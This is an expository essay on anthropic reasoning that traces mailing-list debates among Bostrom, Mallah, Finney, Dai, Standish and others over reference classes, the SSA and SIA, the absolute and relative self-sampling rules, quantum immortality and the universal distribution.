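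So people who know that they have black beards must share a class with people who know that they have white ones. But in the incubator, the answer of 1/2 depends on separating them. If you put both lit moments in one class and leave out only the dark ones, you get 1/3 again. Bostrom suggests that the cases differ because someone with a white beard in the incubator knows that the coin landed heads, whereas someone with a white beard in the three rooms is still uncertain.

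That criterion fails if we change the example slightly. Suppose that on the first theory all three rooms contain black beards. Anyone with a white beard would then know that the second theory is true. If that excludes them from your reference class, your black beard is no evidence for either theory. But it should favor the first theory by 3 to 1, which is more than before. Until somebody finds a better criterion, the split looks like a way of getting the answer Bostrom wanted.

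Bostrom argues only that the split is permissible, so nobody is forced to accept the doomsday argument. In his view, someone willing to accept the consequences for Adam can still keep a single class. He considered asking which rule would give correct answers to the largest share of the observer-moments using it, but calculating that share requires probabilities that depend on the rule. He suspected that the choice of class would always be partly subjective, like the choice of a prior.

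### Everything that could have been you

Mallah saw no theoretical justification for leaving out any observer-moments, and on 16 October 2000 argued for including them all. To compare two models of the universe, you need the probability that you would see what you see, call it *x*, if a given model were true. You can't assume at the start that you see *x*, because the probability would then always be 1. You can assume only that you are an observer-moment. If the model contains N of them and *m* see *x*, you have no reason to think that any is more likely to be you than the others, so the probability is *m*/N. In the incubator, the probability of seeing a black beard is 1/4 on heads and 1/2 on tails, which leads back to 1/3.

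Bostrom first asked why, if you know from the start that you are an observer-moment, you shouldn't also use that knowledge to evaluate the models. You could then say that your existence was more probable if there were many observer-moments, which is the SIA. Bostrom rejected the SIA too, but wanted to hear Mallah's reason for doing so. Bostrom also replied that "I exist and I'm thinking about anthropic reasoning" could be taken as given in advance just as well as "I exist", since you couldn't have found it to be false. By Mallah's argument, the reference class would then contain only moments spent thinking about anthropics.

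The second reply is more damaging because it leaves Mallah's formula intact but removes the reason for applying it to all observer-moments. Bostrom said he was "recently drawn" to a similar class. He was less favourable to another such class in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of the book. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver had tried to reduce the doomsday argument to absurdity by applying it to the minutes of your life since you first heard of it, which would mean you should expect to die before finishing their article. Bostrom answered that the prior probability of dying in the next half hour is tiny, and that a class containing only moments in which the observer is aware of the argument may not be the most plausible one. The moments of other people are also outsiders, and we already know roughly how long people live.

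In June 1999, Finney described an "extra strong" SSA with a reference class even wider than Mallah's. It samples from all the subsystems of all universes, so you might have been a rock. He meant it only to show that the calculation about pi didn't need the SSSA. Dai noticed that for conscious beings the rule gives the same results as the SSSA combined with the SIA, and so neutralizes the doomsday argument. Your chance of being the human with your birth rank is 1/K whether humanity ends early or late, as long as the total number of things, K, is the same in both cases. Dai concluded that the SIA follows from this rule and isn't a basic axiom.

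The calculation requires K to be the same under both hypotheses. The economist Robin Hanson had argued on the Extropians list in August 1998 that we should start from a prior over possible states of the world, including states in which his atoms formed a dead rock, and should not assume that we are random samples of anything. Bostrom replied that if you sample from everything, learning that you are human makes it almost certain that no universes are full of stones, which is clearly wrong.

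Matthew Donald, a Cambridge physicist who reviewed the thesis for the list in September 2000, thought it left open the crucial questions of what counts as an observer and why the SSA should be true. He answered both with his own "many-minds" version of quantum theory, which defines an observer by a mental history. In this theory, all histories branch from one blank starting point, so every observer is a possible development of the same "null observer", and asking which one you are is like asking which path you took. This would give the SSA a physical basis, but only for people who accept Donald's theory.

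Donald also thought that Eve should hardly care about her birth rank, since she knows many far less probable facts about herself, such as the exact pattern of stars she sees. Bostrom gave the usual answer, that a fact is evidence only if it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other, which the pattern of stars presumably isn't. But he agreed that the doomsday argument has little empirical force in a universe like ours, where infinitely many observers may have come before us, and said he had been "stressing that for years".

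### The presumptuous philosopher

Accepting the SIA would avoid the difficult choice of a reference class. Bostrom rejects it mainly because of the presumptuous philosopher, a thought experiment in which a philosopher would call off the physicists' experiment because the SIA already favors the theory with more observers by a trillion to one.

The doomsday argument canceled the SIA's boost in the earlier calculations, but it can't do so here because we know our birth rank among humans, not among all observers everywhere. Our rank among humans is evidence about how many species are short-lived, but not about how many species there are.

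The best reply is that the SSA can be just as presumptuous. Suppose the smaller theory implies a trillion trillion observers, and the physicists learned that we are among the first trillion trillion who will ever live. With all observers in one reference class, our position is a trillion times more likely on the smaller theory, so a philosopher who believes in the SSA could also call the experiment unnecessary. A believer in the SIA would return to even odds and want to see the result. Bostrom can avoid both kinds of presumption only by splitting the reference class, which brings back the problems with beards and betting.

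Bostrom also argues against the SIA directly, much as Leslie did. If a messenger picked someone at random from all *possible* observers and found that this person exists, the news would favor populous worlds. But you could never have learned that you don't exist, so Bostrom argues that your own existence doesn't favor them. This argument seems weaker than the main example. Bostrom accepts that your existence is evidence against theories on which there would probably be no observers, even though nobody could have learned that there were none. So the impossibility of finding otherwise can't be what stops your existence from being evidence for populous worlds.

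The hardest case for the SIA is still the infinite universe, because Bostrom thought nobody should be able to settle an open question in cosmology by thought alone. When Dai proposed using the fraction of the universe's history that consists of observers, Bostrom asked how to define that fraction if the number of observers and the size of the universe may both be infinite. Using the density of observers instead doesn't obviously help, because the density could vary by region, and it would be strange if the answer depended on where the observers happened to be.

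## Absolute and relative weighting of observer-moments

Bostrom's Strong Self-Sampling Assumption is about which moment you are in now. What people usually want to know is what will happen to them next, and the list split over whether the same kind of rule can answer that. One camp held the absolute self-sampling assumption, or ASSA, on which your present moment is like a draw from all observer-moments, weighted by measure. The other held the relative version, or RSSA, on which your next moment is like a draw from only those that continue your present one. (Some members wrote "self-selection" instead of "self-sampling".)

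It isn't clear who coined the names. They were in use by the end of August 1999, when Mallah complained that he used them only because others insisted. He thought the ASSA was a tautology and the RSSA an error. Standish (1999) answered that the ASSA can't just restate the Self-Sampling Assumption, because the ASSA specifies which set to sample from, and the RSSA specifies a different one. The following summer Mallah was still describing "two long-opposed camps, the ASSA (correct) and RSSA (idiotic)".

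Mallah gave his definition on 25 October 1999. The probability that an observation has feature Y, given that it has feature X, is:

p(Y|X) = (measure of observations with X and Y) ÷ (measure of observations with X)

This is the usual formula for conditional probability, with measure in place of frequency. Standish had claimed that it doesn't cover your own age. Jack Mallah's chance of meeting a very old Joe Schmoe depends on how much measure Joe has at that age, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to Jack's own age, because Jack is not independent of himself. Mallah replied by choosing X to be the observation of being Jack and seeing both men's ages, with Joe seeing them too. If both lifespans come from the same distribution, a great age is as probable for Jack as for Joe. That is correct, but X requires both men to be alive, and the dispute was about the branches where one of them has died.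 Jack can see the branches where Joe is dead but not the ones where he himself is.

In July 2000, after looking through Bostrom's thesis, Standish redescribed both rules as examples of the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption with different reference classes. The ASSA's class was all the moments of one individual since birth, and the RSSA's was the future moments adjacent to a given one. Mallah's class contained everybody's moments, so he and Standish meant different things by "ASSA". Other members added further versions, including Youness Ayaita, who joined the debate in 2007 and thought that the ASSA gave every moment equal weight.

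### An observer whose measure halves

If an observer dies each year in half of the remaining branches, by weight, the observer's measure halves every year. Half of the observer's moments, by measure, lie in the first year, a quarter in the second, and so on. Only 1/1,024 (about 0.1%) lie beyond the tenth year. Under the ASSA, the observer should hardly ever expect to be that old.

The argument for quantum immortality starts from the RSSA, under which an observer's next moment must be one that continues the present one. Some such moments always exist, however small their measure, and the observer is alive in all of them. The observer is therefore certain to survive into the next moment, and by the same reasoning into the one after that.

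Mallah's formula gives both answers, depending on X. The probability of being past ten halvings is 0.1% if X is "being this observer", and the probability of being alive is 1 if X is "remembering the present moment". Ayaita argued on these grounds that the rules do not differ categorically and that no fundamental measure over observer-moments is needed. Someone who asks "What will I experience next?" has already restricted the class to moments that include a memory of asking, and quantum mechanics then usually supplies the weights. Someone who wakes from an accident with no memory and asks "Who am I?" needs a different class with different weights. Leaving the class unrestricted gives the ASSA.

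That arithmetic seems right, but it leaves open whether somebody facing death should plan on a survival probability of 1. Baxter (2026) argues in *The Future-Record Model of Everettian Probability* that they shouldn't. Baxter attaches probabilities to physical records, which exist whether or not anyone is left to read them. If the observer survives a potentially lethal measurement with weight *p*, a record of survival has probability *p*. Conditioning on there being a later observer trivially raises this to 1, but the conditional probability doesn't replace the original one. Baxter assumes that a record can be real without an observer, and grants that the model can't refute someone who denies this.

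### The argument from our ordinary ages

Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, argued that our ages show that we aren't immortal. If life continued forever at undiminished measure, an ordinary lifespan would contain a zero share of our moments, yet that is where we find ourselves. Mallah accepted that this doesn't rule out an infinitely long tail whose total measure is finite, as in the halving example, but denied that such a tail is immortality in any meaningful sense.

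Stathis Papaioannou, another member, thought it was. Suppose everyone lives for exactly 120 years and one minute. A random moment of your life almost certainly won't fall in the last minute, but you will certainly reach it. Papaioannou argued that you should likewise expect to find yourself a few decades old and also expect to pass 1,000 eventually. Standish replied that the ASSA gives no such guarantee, because it treats whatever you will experience as a random draw.

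Papaioannou was right that our ages are no evidence against a thin enough tail. The guarantee is more doubtful, because all of your measure reaches the last minute in the 120-year case, while less than a thousandth of it gets past ten years in the halving example.

When Mallah's paper came up on the list in February 2009, Standish objected that its argument "predicts that we should be neonatal infants". He seems to have thought that a person's measure shrinks as they split into more versions. Mallah answered convincingly that if you split into N versions, each has on average 1/N of your measure, so the total stays the same until some of them die. If 10% of people die between the ages of 4 and 30, being 30 is only slightly less likely than being 4, and since adulthood lasts longer than childhood, you are more likely to be an adult than a child.

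Standish had made a stronger objection in July 2000. He argued that a rule that treats all moments of a life as equivalent is the wrong one for predicting your own age. Papaioannou developed the same thought in 2009. If you survived something very risky as a child, your childhood moments have far more measure than your adult ones, but you aren't going to jump back into them. Mallah replied that nothing is drawn at random when a person splits. Depending on how you define "you", either you become all your successors, or you are a single moment and they are other people. Marchal told Mallah he was brave to discuss the paper there, since the RSSA had won on the list.

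Mallah thought that believers in quantum immortality were confusing measure with probability. Suppose a quantum gun has a 50% chance of killing you. Everyone who can look back afterwards is alive, so among those observations the probability of survival is 100%. But only half of your measure is left, because the surviving branch doesn't gain what the other one lost. If one branch could carry your full measure alone, a harmless measurement with two outcomes would double your measure, as cloning would. Mallah also imagined a gun that takes several minutes to kill. Nobody would call that gun safe, and the survivors are no better off if the others die instantly instead.

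*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a recent philosophy paper, avoids the slow gun by considering only deaths without warning, such as those from vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything before anyone could see it coming. The paper divides supporters of many worlds into "immortalists", such as Tegmark, and "mortalists", such as the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace. It argues that the two groups are answering different questions. "What should I expect to happen?" covers every branch, while "In which future should I expect to find myself?" covers only the branches where I have a successor. The paper finds nothing in the physics to stop a purely self-interested person from caring only about the second question, so the disagreement is about values.

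Papineau argues that surviving the gun isn't evidence for many worlds, because you learn that *you* survived, which is no more likely on many worlds than on any other theory. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, this requires a hidden fact, beyond body and memory, about which person is really you, and mortalists like Carroll don't believe in such facts. But Mallah reached the same conclusion without one. If 200 out of 10 billion people try the experiment, about 100 survive whether or not many worlds is true, so your chance of being one of those survivors is the same either way. He made an exception for someone who is the only observer ever to exist, whose survival through many rounds would be evidence for many worlds. The answer therefore depends on whether there are bystanders, just as the doomsday argument depended on whether there were outsiders.

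### Mazer's water tanks

Mazer found both rules plausible and spent several years trying to keep them. He compared each observer-moment to a tank that constantly pumps water into other tanks. The amount of water in a tank is the absolute probability of that moment, and the rates at which it pumps into other tanks give the probabilities of what comes next. In June 2005, Mazer proposed that the ASSA applies to your current moment and the RSSA to your next one, and that the two agree if every tank receives as much water as it loses. With three moments, A, B and C, the weight of C must equal the total flow into it. That total is A's weight times the probability that C comes after A, plus the corresponding products for B and for C itself. The same holds for A and B.

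Suppose A always leads to B, B leads to A or C with equal probability, and C always leads to A. The balanced weights are then 40% for A, 40% for B and 20% for C. Here the relative probabilities determine the absolute ones. In Mazer's first version, from February 2004, the relative probabilities also depended on the absolute ones, and he hoped that a theory of consciousness would allow a unique solution for both.

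A balanced system can't include a person who simply gets older forever, because nothing refills the early years. In the halving example, each year's tank holds half as much as the one before, so half of the outflow has to go somewhere other than the same person's next year. Mazer accepted this and called the result "immortality with amnesia". As you approach death, your experience might become simpler, then grow more complex again as somebody else's, with no memory of your life. His 2007 idea of minds that absorb one another by reliving whole lives was another way to get the same result.

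George Levy compared an absolute distribution over moments to an absolute frame of reference in space, an assumption that we may not need. Standish granted that a theory can contain both kinds of measure, but not that you can reason as if you were sampled from both. In his version of the RSSA, only the moment of birth comes from an absolute measure. Papaioannou held that changes in absolute measure make no difference to the person living through them. In 2007 he added that the moment before a coin toss might have a thousand times the measure of the moments after it, in which case Mazer's equations fail.

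Mazer's scheme is consistent, but it depends on a theory of how well one moment continues another, and nobody has one. It also preserves endless experience by giving up memory, which many people would regard as dying.

### Finney's universal distribution

Mallah could take his measure from quantum mechanics, but if every possible universe exists, the measure has to come from something more general. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, took it from computer programs. He assumed that only information patterns exist, including numbers, universes, observers and observer-moments. A pattern's measure is the fraction of all possible programs that output it when run on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. This is the "universal distribution", the UD in the title.

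Each extra bit in a program halves its share of the possible inputs, so simple patterns get far more weight than complicated ones. A pattern that needs ten more bits gets roughly a thousandth of the weight. Copies of a pattern, even exact ones, add to its weight. Finney suspected that most of our weight comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe where observers evolve and one that picks out a particular observer. Both parts together can be much shorter than a program that spells out the observer directly.

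He chose this distribution because any other that a computer could approximate gives each pattern at most a fixed multiple of the weight this one does. For the same reason, changing the machine changes each pattern's weight by at most a fixed multiple, though that multiple may be very large.

Finney was less confident about how to get from measure to experience. His bridging principle was "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." He admitted that this was vague and seems to imply that you might be a table or the number 3. He suggested comparing yourself only with patterns of similar nature and complexity. He also had no settled account of time, and did not know whether you become a different pattern later or stay the same one. The measure is impossible to compute exactly, but Finney thought approximations were good enough.

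### Dai's die and the copies

Dai had once held a similar view, and in September 2007 he explained why he had given up the ASSA half of it. In his thought experiment, a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer you can't escape. He throws a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and will support your family if you guess correctly whether it landed on 0. If the die landed on 0, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer. The copies are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

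Assume each outcome happens in one of ten equally weighted universes. The last two rows of the table are for a variant in which each copy that guesses correctly wins its own prize.

| | Die lands on 0 | Die lands on 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Universes | 1 | 9 |
| Copies of you | 91 | 9 |
| Families helped if you say "0" | 1 | 0 |
| Families helped if you say "not 0" | 0 | 9 |
| Private prizes if you say "0" | 91 | 0 |
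| Private prizes if you say "not 0" | 0 | 9 |

Under the ASSA, your credence that the die landed on 0 should be 91/100. Dai would still answer "not 0", because that helps his family in nine times as many universes. He thought the ASSA seems natural only because nobody has been able to copy minds. Without copying, the measure of your observer-moment is proportional to the measure of the outcomes you can affect, so it doesn't matter which measure you use.

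Papaioannou pointed out that the case is lopsided because the scientist copies you but not your family. The problem would change if he copied them as well, or if you wanted a reward for yourself. Finney asked why the copies had to be identical. If they lived apart for hours or days, the idea that you were one of the 91 would be compelling, but you would still answer "not 0" for your family's sake. Finney concluded that the experiment was flawed, since people would ignore the probability when choosing even if they plainly accepted it.

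Dai replied that the copies had to be identical so that they couldn't give conflicting answers. He agreed that the 0.91 was intuitively appealing, but asked "why bother?" if we end up ignoring it. He said we can always choose correctly by considering the measures of the outcomes directly. Ayaita agreed, and said the same of the RSSA, since what you will experience next isn't the only thing you can care about.

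Finney's point is a good defense of the credence. With private prizes, saying "0" wins 91 and saying "not 0" wins nine, as a credence of 0.91 would suggest. With the family, the 91 copies share a single result, so each accounts for only 1/91 of it. Weighting the credence accordingly gives 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 for "0" against 0.09 for "not 0", which matches Dai's nine to one. So someone can believe that the die probably landed on 0 and still bet against it. The case is an argument only against using a credence as betting odds without asking how many copies share the stake.

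Dai is right that you don't need the credence to make this choice, because you already know which universes exist and what you want. You may still need it to find out which universes exist. Mallah's 2009 paper makes the same distinction, using ratios of measure to test theories and the measures themselves to make decisions. This is also why he thought the quantum gun was a bad bet even for someone who is sure to remember only surviving.

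Discussion of Finney's combination continued after the objection. *LessWrong's UDASSA*, an index page on a discussion forum, lists posts about it by Paul Christiano in 2011 and Joe Carlsmith in 2021, a 2019 post in which Dai returns to the objection, and a May 2026 post in which David Matolcsi applies the combination to infinite ethics.
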